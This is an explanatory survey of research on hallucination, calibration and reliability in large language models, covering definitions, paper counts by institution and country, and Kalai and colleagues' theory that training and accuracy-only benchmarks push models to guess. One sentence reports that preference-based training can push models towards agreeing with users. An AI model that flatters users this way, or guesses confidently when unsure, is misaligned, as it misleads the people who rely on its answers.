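# Who works on reliability and error reduction in large language models, and how the research is organised

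## What reliability research covers and how the field formed

Large language models are computer programs trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word. People use them, through products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents and draft text, but their output is sometimes false and reads as fluently as when it is true. Reliability research studies how often these errors occur, what causes them, how users or programs can detect them, and how developers can build systems that make fewer. Most of the researchers are computer scientists, though doctors, lawyers and others whose work suffers from wrong answers have joined them. No single body directs the research, and researchers have never fully agreed on a name for what they study.

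### One wrong answer

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the research by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives a simple example of an error. A user asks a model to name the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona.

The model's answer is a *hallucination*, a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source. The answer lacks *factuality*, which means agreement with established facts. *Faithfulness* means agreement with a document or other source given to the model. If the user had pasted in a chronicle that wrongly named Urraca, the same answer would have been faithful to the chronicle but still false. A summary can also be factual but unfaithful, if it adds a true fact that the original document does not contain.

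*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the common example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 30% of them. Similarly, a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives answers with 70% confidence. One answer about Afonso II therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated. A calibrated model still makes mistakes, but readers can judge from its stated confidence how likely a mistake is.

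The model could also have replied that it did not know, which is called *abstention*. But evading questions that a model should be able to answer is also a fault, which Zhang and colleagues list as "under-informativeness", separate from hallucination. *Reliability*, the broadest of these terms, is the degree to which a system gives correct and consistent results across questions, repeated runs and conditions of use. A model that names Dulce on one run and Urraca on the next is unreliable, even for the user who happened to get the right answer.

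Abstention also complicates the *hallucination rate*, the figure readers meet most often. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all the questions, 25% of those it attempted, and 50% of those it did not get right. Researchers have reason to report any of these shares, so a hallucination rate means little unless readers know its denominator.

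### Where errors enter and where developers can catch them

A model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus and picks up grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. *Post-training* then shapes how it answers. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual steps of post-training. The model learns from examples of instructions with good responses, and is then trained with *reinforcement learning*, which scores its outputs and adjusts it towards higher scores. Many products add *retrieval*, which fetches documents when a user asks a question so that the model can answer from them.

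Errors can enter at each of these points. Text from the web contains fabricated and outdated claims and leaves many facts out, and models can wrongly treat words that often occur together as factually linked. There is also a statistical argument that pretraining alone produces some false statements. In post-training, as Zhang and colleagues explain, examples that call for facts the model never acquired encourage it to make answers up. Scores based on what people prefer can push it towards agreeing with the user. The model also writes its answer one piece at a time, so an early error may lead it to make further false statements that fit the first, an effect researchers call snowballing. Retrieval helps with missing or outdated facts, but Huang and colleagues warn that systems using it still hallucinate. The search may return a page about the wrong King Afonso, for example, or the model may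 misreport what the correct page says.

Developers can intervene at the same points. They can filter the pretraining text and use post-training to reward the model for declining to answer when it is unsure. After the model answers, another program can compare the answer with retrieved documents or with other answers to the same question.

### From summaries to chatbots

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of "hallucination" in computing to computer vision, where it was a positive term for inventing plausible detail to sharpen a blurred image or fill a gap in it. Researchers working on text later used the word for a fault. By 2017, machine translation specialists were reporting fluent output that was unrelated to the source sentence.

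In the same year, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) published *Faithful to the Original*, to their knowledge the first study of faithfulness in systems that summarise text in new words. They found fake facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading system. One news sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian refugees had been postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme. In the system's summary, the refugees were postponed and the agency pulled out of Bosnia. This summary still scored well on the standard measure, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a human. Cao and colleagues extracted short statements of who did what from the source and fed them to the model alongside the original sentence, which by their count cut fake summaries by 80%.

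Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran a much larger check at Google Research. For each of 500 BBC articles, three trained annotators read five one-sentence summaries, four from different systems and one from the BBC's journalists, and marked every passage that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one. Most of these passages added material from outside the article, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. The figures are high partly because the journalists' summaries often contain true details missing from the article, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add things. Word overlap was again a poor measure of faithfulness, and software that tests whether one text logically follows from another did better.

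Copying whole sentences would avoid most of these errors, but it produces poor summaries. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on automatic checks for summaries, reported that factual errors became more common as summaries copied less of their source.

Ji and colleagues gathered this work into the first general survey. They defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and this became the standard definition. They divided hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the source, and *extrinsic* ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. The definition assumes that there is a source. Ji and colleagues found no settled definition for systems that answer questions from general knowledge.

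OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most of its users asked questions without supplying a source document and expected the answers to be true. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 databases for definitions of "hallucination" up to October 2023 and found them in 333 of 3,753 records. Before ChatGPT, hardly any definitions came from outside computer science. Afterwards, researchers in medicine, law and other fields wrote their own, and the number of papers rose steeply.

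Two further surveys adapted the older vocabulary to chatbots. Huang and colleagues separated *factuality hallucination* from *faithfulness hallucination*. One of their examples of the factual kind is a claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, which the record contradicts. The other is a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. They classed departures from the user's instruction, the supplied text, or the model's own reasoning as faithfulness hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues sorted errors by what they conflict with, and noted that recent research concentrates on conflicts with fact.

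| Survey | First posted | Journal | Authors' affiliations | Main division of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | February 2022 | *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2023 | All 11 at one centre of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Intrinsic; extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2023 | *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, 2025 | 8 at Harbin Institute of Technology, 3 at Huawei | Factuality; faithfulness |
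| Zhang and colleagues | September 2023 | *Computational Linguistics*, December 2025 | 8 at Tencent AI Lab, 7 at universities and other institutes | Conflict with the input, with the model's earlier text, or with fact |

The listed affiliations understate companies' involvement. Four of the seven authors outside Tencent worked on the survey as interns there, so 12 of the 15 authors worked at the company. Cao also listed a university affiliation but did the 2017 study as an intern at Microsoft Research. Zhang and colleagues posted their first version on 3 September 2023, and the journal version appeared more than two years later. By then, companies had replaced some of the models in its table of results, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

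### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. Ji and colleagues defended using the term for generated text because hallucinated text also seems real and is hard to tell from genuine text. Psychiatrists objected that a language model has no senses to misperceive with, and that the metaphor associates people with schizophrenia with a software fault. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, proposed "AI misinformation" instead. The review of the debate in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) includes the philosophical objection that a model generates text without regard to whether it is true, so any word for mistaken perception misdescribes the failure.

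The main alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive, for instance in dementia. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, preferred it because it implies no sensory experience, but conceded that fewer people understand it. Maleki and colleagues reasonably replied that "confabulation" also has ties to mental illness, and leaned towards "fact fabrication". *Confabulation* (2024), which sets out the case for the newer term, acknowledges that papers on language processing commonly use the two words interchangeably.

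Researchers who distinguish confabulation from other errors draw the line in different places. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question several times about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite case, a confident error that persists however the question is rephrased. They would class the wrong sotorasib answer as a "semantic illusion", because the model can produce the right one. *ReFACT* (2025), a set of test questions on science, applies "confabulation" to fluent text with subtle factual mistakes, regardless of whether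 the mistakes recur.

The disagreement affects what researchers count. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Other papers may count "I don't know" together with false claims, so a model that abstains more often looks no more reliable. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The survey was small, and a search by title misses studies that call their subject factuality or faithfulness. Still, other reviews, including *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026), also found no definition that everyone accepts.

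### Who does the work, and what evidence there is

Model companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the systems and publish *system cards*, documents that report a model's tests and known weaknesses. University groups develop theory and methods for detecting errors, often using models that anyone can download. Benchmark builders, who may work at companies or universities, write standard sets of questions such as TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Outside investigators, including doctors, lawyers and journalists, check the answers that products give in ordinary use. Funders include government agencies and technology firms, and both can support the same paper. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), a study of summarisation, acknowledges support from Samsung, Amazon and IARPA, the American intelligence research agency.

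Evidence about the field is similarly scattered. Counts of papers show who publishes and on what, but they miss work that companies do not publish. Theory and experiments cover the causes of errors and possible remedies, usually under simplified conditions. Benchmarks allow comparison between models, while studies of everyday use cover the questions people really ask. Evidence on how the work is organised comes from company documents, which are self-reported, and funding records, which rarely cover private spending. Surveys show what researchers believe remains unsolved.

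## What counts of papers show about the field

Several research groups have counted papers on the failings of language models, mostly by searching titles and abstracts in large databases. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers research on limitations of every kind, from faulty reasoning to social bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of five AI companies and six American universities. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on models that write code. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2025) sorts papers on trust and ethics by country.

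Each group defined its subject differently, and none counted reliability research specifically. The counts also end between February and May 2025, so they leave out more than a year of publications.

### How large a topic hallucination is

Kostikova and colleagues began with 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Of these, 227,257 came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The other 18,578 came from leading conferences and one journal, nearly all in language processing. The researchers call this smaller set "ACL", after the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these venues.

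They first kept the 64,110 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 terms, such as "LLM", "prompting" or "hallucination". They then used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to rate from 0 to 5 how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models. The final set was the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher. To check the model's ratings, the researchers compared them with human ratings of 445 abstracts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.74 between the model and the human raters, and 0.75 among the human raters.

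The count understates work on remedies because it includes only papers rated 3 or higher. This excluded 24,721 papers rated 2, whose abstracts mentioned a limitation briefly, for instance to justify a new method. One abstract that human raters gave a 2 describes models' overconfidence about questions with no definite answer, then proposes a way to train them to respond better. This is reliability research by any ordinary standard.

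Kostikova and colleagues sorted the 14,648 papers by topic in two ways. HDBSCAN, a clustering program, places each paper in at most one group of papers with similar content. LlooM drafts a list of topics, then uses a language model to check whether each paper belongs to each topic. A paper can therefore count towards several LlooM topics, and the average arXiv paper had 1.8.

Hallucination was a large topic under both methods, but its rank varied. Under LlooM, it came fourth among both ACL papers in 2024 and arXiv papers. Under HDBSCAN, it came joint second among the ACL papers and sixth among the arXiv papers. Reasoning ranked first among the ACL papers under both methods.

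LlooM also produced a "trustworthiness" topic for the arXiv papers, covering concerns about the reliability of a model's output. It included 12% of arXiv papers on language models in 2024, compared with 4.6% for hallucination. The topic was too broad to be a better measure of reliability research than hallucination. For example, it contained a paper with the complaint that ChatGPT is closed-source and has drawbacks in cost and data protection. The researchers left the topic out of their human check of the groupings because it overlapped so much with others.

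### Growth since ChatGPT

The share of arXiv papers on language models that LlooM classified under hallucination rose from 1.28% in 2022 to 4.14% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That 223% increase was the largest for any topic that year. The share then changed little, at 4.64% in 2024 and 4.40% in the first three months of 2025. In the ACL collection, the share rose more steadily, from 3.2% in 2022 to 5.2% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2024.

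Part of this growth in hallucination research reflects the growth of research on limitations in general, which rose from about 10% of language-model papers in early 2022 to about a third by 2025. To find out whether hallucination research grew faster than research on other limitations, Kostikova and colleagues calculated its share of limitation papers in each quarter and applied the Mann–Kendall test, a test for a consistent upward or downward trend.

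The test compares every pair of quarters and records whether the later one is higher or lower. The 13 quarters in the arXiv data make 78 pairs. Subtracting the falls from the rises and dividing by 78 gives τ (tau), which is 1 if every later quarter is higher and 0 if rises and falls balance. Under HDBSCAN, τ was 0.51, or about 59 rises and 19 falls. If there were no trend, chance would produce a result this strong less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). Under LlooM, τ was 0.38, or about 54 rises and 24 falls. By the test's standard formula, this gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Both methods show an upward trend, and the significant result differs from the non-significant one by only about five of the 78 pairs.

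The two methods also assign different papers to hallucination. Of the arXiv papers that at least one method assigned to it, both assigned only 48%. For example, LlooM has a separate topic for overconfidence, whereas HDBSCAN tends to group such papers under hallucination. The share of papers that LlooM assigned to hallucination rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off, a pattern the Mann–Kendall test is weak at detecting. The safest reading is that interest in hallucination jumped in 2023 and has since grown about as fast as interest in other failings, or slightly faster.

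The study also reports a much larger rise, 867% in 2023 under HDBSCAN, from a starting share of 0.03%. The caption describes these as shares of language-model papers, but the numbers fit only if they are shares of all the arXiv papers in the collection, including those on other subjects. In that case, 0.03% is about 16 papers, so the 867% is not comparable with the 223%.

Among ACL papers, "uncertainty" was the only HDBSCAN topic with a significant upward trend. It covers poor calibration and answers that change with the wording of a prompt, and it grew from 5–6% of limitation papers in mid-2022 to over 10% by late 2024. Kostikova and colleagues point out that such shares measure how much attention researchers give to a fault, not how serious it is.

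### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues work mainly at the AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council in the United States. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex contains no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI. A keyword search followed by a check with an OpenAI model identified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. (The paper gives totals for "all generative AI" that add up to only 8,261. They reach 9,439 once the 1,178 are added, so that row appears to cover only the remaining papers.)

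Papers in computer science can have dozens of authors at many institutions, and crediting each institution with the whole paper would inflate the totals. Strauss and colleagues used *fractional counting*, which divides credit for a paper among institutions by their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company receives credit for half the paper and half the paper's citations. An author with several affiliations counts towards only one, and the 11 institutions in the study take priority.

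Fractional counting depends on the affiliations that authors list. For example, Tencent would receive 0.53 of the survey by Zhang and colleagues, but 0.8 if the count included the four authors who interned there.

The results below cover all research on generative AI from the 11 institutions, not only research on reliability.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers (fractional) | Citations (fractional) |
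|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford University | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 23 | 421 | 9,705 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 20 | 607 | 12,276 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
| **All six universities** | **22** | **3,578** | **78,858** |
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
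| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind (with Google) | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | **78** | **1,527** | **119,845** |

The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the companies received about 50% more citations. Google accounts for 63% of the companies' papers and 58% of their citations. Its published output fell more steeply than the others' between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it now withholds some research for competitive reasons.

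The 1,178 papers on safety and reliability show a similar pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind stands out by number of papers. The companies' citations are mainly for work on testing models and on alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend.

### What citations leave out

A citation shows that another author found a paper worth mentioning. That author may have used its method, disagreed with it, or needed a standard reference for a familiar idea. None of these reasons shows that the paper made a model more accurate. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. Strauss and colleagues add that citation counts do not measure originality, since universities often establish ideas that companies then refine.

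Citation totals can also depend on a few papers. The data omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably underestimate the companies' influence.

Strauss and colleagues tested whether the companies' advantage came from their choice of topics. After they controlled for topic, a corporate paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. But the companies may also have better-known authors, more computing power or products that attract attention, and the test cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of research quality.

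Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, so their count leaves out any testing, however thorough, that a company published only in a system card.

### Why the counts disagree

Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the 9,439 papers for short lists of terms to see which risks the papers dealt with. Their list for "accuracy" covers hallucinations, coding errors, coding inaccuracy, factual inaccuracy and factual error. After fractional counting, it matched 28 of the 3,578 university papers and 24 of the 1,527 corporate papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that hallucination is among the areas with significant research gaps, whereas Kostikova and colleagues find it a leading topic.

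The disagreement comes partly from the choice of words. A paper on calibration, truthfulness or faithfulness counts towards "accuracy" only if it also uses one of the listed terms. LlooM instead used a language model to judge whether a passage mentioned inaccurate or fabricated content, whatever the wording. This method finds more relevant papers, but it may also include some that mention errors only as one problem among several.

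The samples differ as well. Kostikova and colleagues searched for papers from 2022 onwards in the places where language researchers publish. Strauss and colleagues took all the generative AI papers from 11 institutions, starting in 2020, when few people used chatbots and the word "hallucination" was less common. Their sample also leaves out most of the world's universities and every company in China.

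The counts differ most in their denominators. Kostikova and colleagues call hallucination a leading topic because they compare it with other limitations of language models. Even in their data, it accounts for a small share of all papers on language models, and the share is even smaller when the total includes papers on other subjects.

| Count | Base | Share on hallucination or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
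| Kostikova and colleagues, LlooM | ACL papers on language models, 2024 | 7.2% |
| Kostikova and colleagues, LlooM | arXiv papers on language models, 2024 | 4.6% |
| Strauss and colleagues, companies | Papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1.6% |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities | Papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | 0.8% |
| Kostikova and colleagues, HDBSCAN | All arXiv papers collected, 2024 | 0.7% |

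The lowest share in the table comes from the study that ranks hallucination highly, so the two findings are compatible. Hallucination can be one of the most studied faults of language models and still be the subject of very few papers on generative AI. Counting papers cannot settle whether 1% is too little, because that depends on how much research the problem needs.

The "accuracy" figures also fit poorly with the claim that companies in particular neglect the problems of deployed systems. If companies do neglect some risks, hallucination is the weakest example, because accuracy makes up twice as large a share of their papers as of the universities'. It is the largest of the eight risk areas for companies, with 24 papers, followed by medicine and finance with 9 each. The universities have 53 papers on medicine.

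Only 55% of the accuracy papers, which mention hallucinations or factual errors, are in the set of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The keywords for that set include "robustness", "trust" and "evaluation", but not "hallucination", "accuracy" or "reliability". Studies that treat that set as all reliability research would miss nearly half of the accuracy papers.

### The argument for outside access

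Strauss and colleagues use their counts to argue that independent researchers need data on how people use AI products. Companies hold records of users' conversations, reports of failures and internal measurements of performance. Outsiders mostly study incidents that reach the press, or small collections of chats that users have shared. This matters for research on hallucination because how often users get false answers depends on what they ask, and only the companies can see that on a large scale.

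They propose a system modelled on trade reporting in financial markets. For high-risk uses, a company would provide a secure connection to three kinds of data: records of use with personal details protected, traces of the steps a system took to produce an answer, and a description of each model's version, training and known limitations. Approved academics would see limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. A researcher could combine the traces and descriptions to link a type of error to the model that made it.

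Strauss and colleagues accept that the records could expose companies to lawsuits. They suggest giving companies that take part legal protection, as American banks have when they report suspicious transactions in good faith. They also note that software for monitoring language models already records much of this information in similar formats, so little extra technical work should be needed.

The paper counts support only part of this argument. Papers in the eight risk areas make up 6% of the universities' output and 4% of the companies'. Lack of data could explain the low figure for universities, but the companies have the data and publish an even smaller share. They more likely lack reasons to publish. Giving outsiders access would let others do the research, but it would not give the companies more reason to publish. The counts also don't measure how much the companies study these problems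 in private. The strongest support for the proposal is the unequal access itself, which does not depend on the paper counts.

### Countries

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues searched the Web of Science database of scholarly publications on 21 February 2025. They looked for papers that combined a term for language models or generative AI with a word beginning "trust" or "ethic", and kept 2,006 peer-reviewed articles and conference papers. They assigned each one to the country of its corresponding author, who handles enquiries about the paper.

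| Country | Papers | Share of total | Share of the country's papers with authors abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 610 | 30.4% | 18.0% |
| China | 210 | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| United Kingdom | 148 | 7.4% | 45.9% |
| Germany | 102 | 5.1% | 32.4% |
| Australia | 85 | 4.2% | 36.5% |

Counting each paper by its corresponding author's country gives that country all the credit. A paper by nine researchers in China and one in the United States counts as a US paper if the US researcher is the corresponding author. Fractional counting would divide the credit between the two countries, and could noticeably change the shares of countries whose researchers often work with colleagues abroad.

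The figures do not reliably show who works on reducing errors. The researchers did not search for "hallucination", "factuality" or "calibration", and the three most cited papers discuss the promise and risks of ChatGPT in education, business and healthcare. Only 68 of the papers had a word beginning with "trust" in the abstract, which suggests that most of the collection concerns ethics in general. The researchers' claim of continued momentum is also doubtful. They base it on the 213 papers from early 2025, but they project 1,278 for the full year, fewer than the 1,434 they found for 2024.

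China's share of technical research on hallucination is probably higher than 10.5%. Gao and colleagues' review has eight authors, six of whom work at universities in mainland China. The three general surveys of hallucination also came largely from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. Four surveys are too few to estimate a percentage, but they show that a comparison limited to American institutions leaves out a lot of work.

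### Preprints and kinds of paper

Much of this research circulates as preprints, papers that authors post before or without peer review. The peer-reviewed papers that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected also rely on preprints, citing the preprint server arXiv 10,237 times, ten times as often as the next source, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Preprints suit this field because models change every few months and journal publication can take years, as it did for the survey by Zhang and colleagues. But readers have to judge a preprint's methods without the help of reviewers.

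The review by Gao and colleagues covers one small area, code hallucination. A model hallucinates in code when, for example, it calls a linear regression function that the software library NumPy does not contain. The code looks normal but fails when run. Gao and colleagues searched three databases on 25 May 2025 and added some papers by hand. They found 5 papers on code hallucination from 2023, 20 from 2024 and 13 from the first months of 2025. At that pace, the full year would produce more than 30.

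Preprints made up 54% of this work, conference papers 30% and journal articles 16%. The review's rules exclude "grey literature", meaning work outside formal publication, but Gao and colleagues made an exception for arXiv because so much important computer science research appears there. Their figures need some caution because the yearly counts add up to 38, although the final selection has 36 papers on code. Gao and colleagues also describe a single survey as 1% of the papers, when one in 36 is nearly 3%.

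Most of the papers (58%) propose new methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. Another 27% are empirical studies of how models behave, and 14% introduce benchmarks. Kostikova and colleagues filtered out papers that mention a fault only briefly before proposing a remedy. If research on hallucination in ordinary text has a similar balance, papers that propose remedies may be the most common kind in the field, and the filter had a larger effect than it first appears.

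Preprints also complicate the totals. Kostikova and colleagues kept arXiv papers that later appeared at ACL conferences, so they counted some work twice in their total of 14,648 papers. Counting only peer-reviewed papers would avoid this, but it would have excluded more than half of the research in the code review.

The arXiv categories show which specialists are involved. Of the arXiv papers on limitations, 58.7% have computation and language as their main category, compared with 8.7% for artificial intelligence, 6.6% for computer vision and 3.3% for machine learning. In the language category, hallucination had overtaken bias and fairness as a topic by the end of 2023. Computer vision researchers focus more on how models combine images with text, and information retrieval researchers divide their work among hallucination, reasoning and the correction of outdated knowledge.

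## Theory: why language models make confident errors

A language model asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data could answer "I don't know", but it often gives a date instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

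The four authors, three at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trace confident errors to both stages of training. They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses about facts it could not learn. Developers then judge models by tests that count only correct answers, so they have little reason to train models to stop guessing. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same argument and adds an experiment.

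### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues start by comparing the task of producing valid text with the task of telling valid text from errors. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assume that the pretraining text contains no errors. They then define a test, "Is-It-Valid", in which each item must be labelled as valid or an error. Half of the items come from the pretraining text and half are random errors.

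Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The first theorem links the model's score on the test to the errors it makes when writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the share of the training text those texts make up.

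The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. If a false statement is labelled "valid", the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate. If a true statement is labelled "error", the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model must give the missing probability to other texts below the 1/|E| threshold, and nearly all of these are false when errors far outnumber valid texts.

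Birthdays fit this case, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. If nothing in the training text indicates a person's birthday, a classifier can only guess, so its misclassification rate is one half. The theorem then gives the model an error rate of almost 100%, which is correct, since a random guess at a date is wrong 364 times in 365.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that correction.

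Errors also arise when there is a pattern but the model represents it badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it processes text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one D. Better models can remove this kind of error, but they still can't work out a birthday that is missing from their training text.

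### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how often a model will face questions it had no chance to learn. It covers "arbitrary facts", under these conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of equally likely ones, so no answer is a clue to another.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text consists of N examples of questions with responses, none of them false. Some responses may be "I don't know", which counts as valid.
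- The model later meets questions as often as they come up in the training text.

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A calibrated pretrained model gives false answers at least about as often as its training text states facts that appear there only once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern birthdays that appear only once. Since m is 364, the term 2/m takes off about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the next term takes off another half point, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 19%. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%". With only a million examples, that term takes off almost 12 points, and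 the theorem guarantees an error rate of only at least about 8%.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 80 of 100 statements are about ten celebrities and the other 20 are each about a different person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though two-thirds of the people appear only once.

The theorem uses facts that appear once in the training text to estimate how much that text leaves out. It does not claim that models get those facts wrong. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The share of observations that occur once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of further statements would concern birthdays that the model has never seen. A calibrated model produces dates for these people as often as the training text would, but it can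 only guess them.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof. Its main step is that training cannot depend on answers missing from the text, so the correct answers to unseen questions can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training ends. The supplement also describes a simple program that comes close to the error floor. The program memorises every answer it has seen, guesses the rest while remaining calibrated, and has an error rate of at most about the singleton rate. It outputs "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in the training text, so including some abstentions in the text does not eliminate the guesses.

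The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear many times in any large corpus. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. But the theorem does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, because books and articles usually appear in many places, such as CVs and reference lists. These errors do not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. The researchers suggest that poor representation inside the model could be to blame.

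### Why guessing survives post-training

The minimum applies only while a model stays calibrated. Post-training can change the model's calibration by teaching it to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise have guessed. Most tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Abstaining is then never the best strategy, however unsure the model is, because even a wild guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring.

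Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that are influential or appear on prominent leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to give replies to real users' requests a mark out of ten. The suggested mark is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a wrong guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

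On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

### Charging for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule based on a chosen confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

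At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 75% the two choices are equal. (The preprint's text gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* paper.)

The penalty of 3 would reverse the SimpleQA ranking, with GPT-5-mini averaging −0.46 points per question and o4-mini −2.10. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

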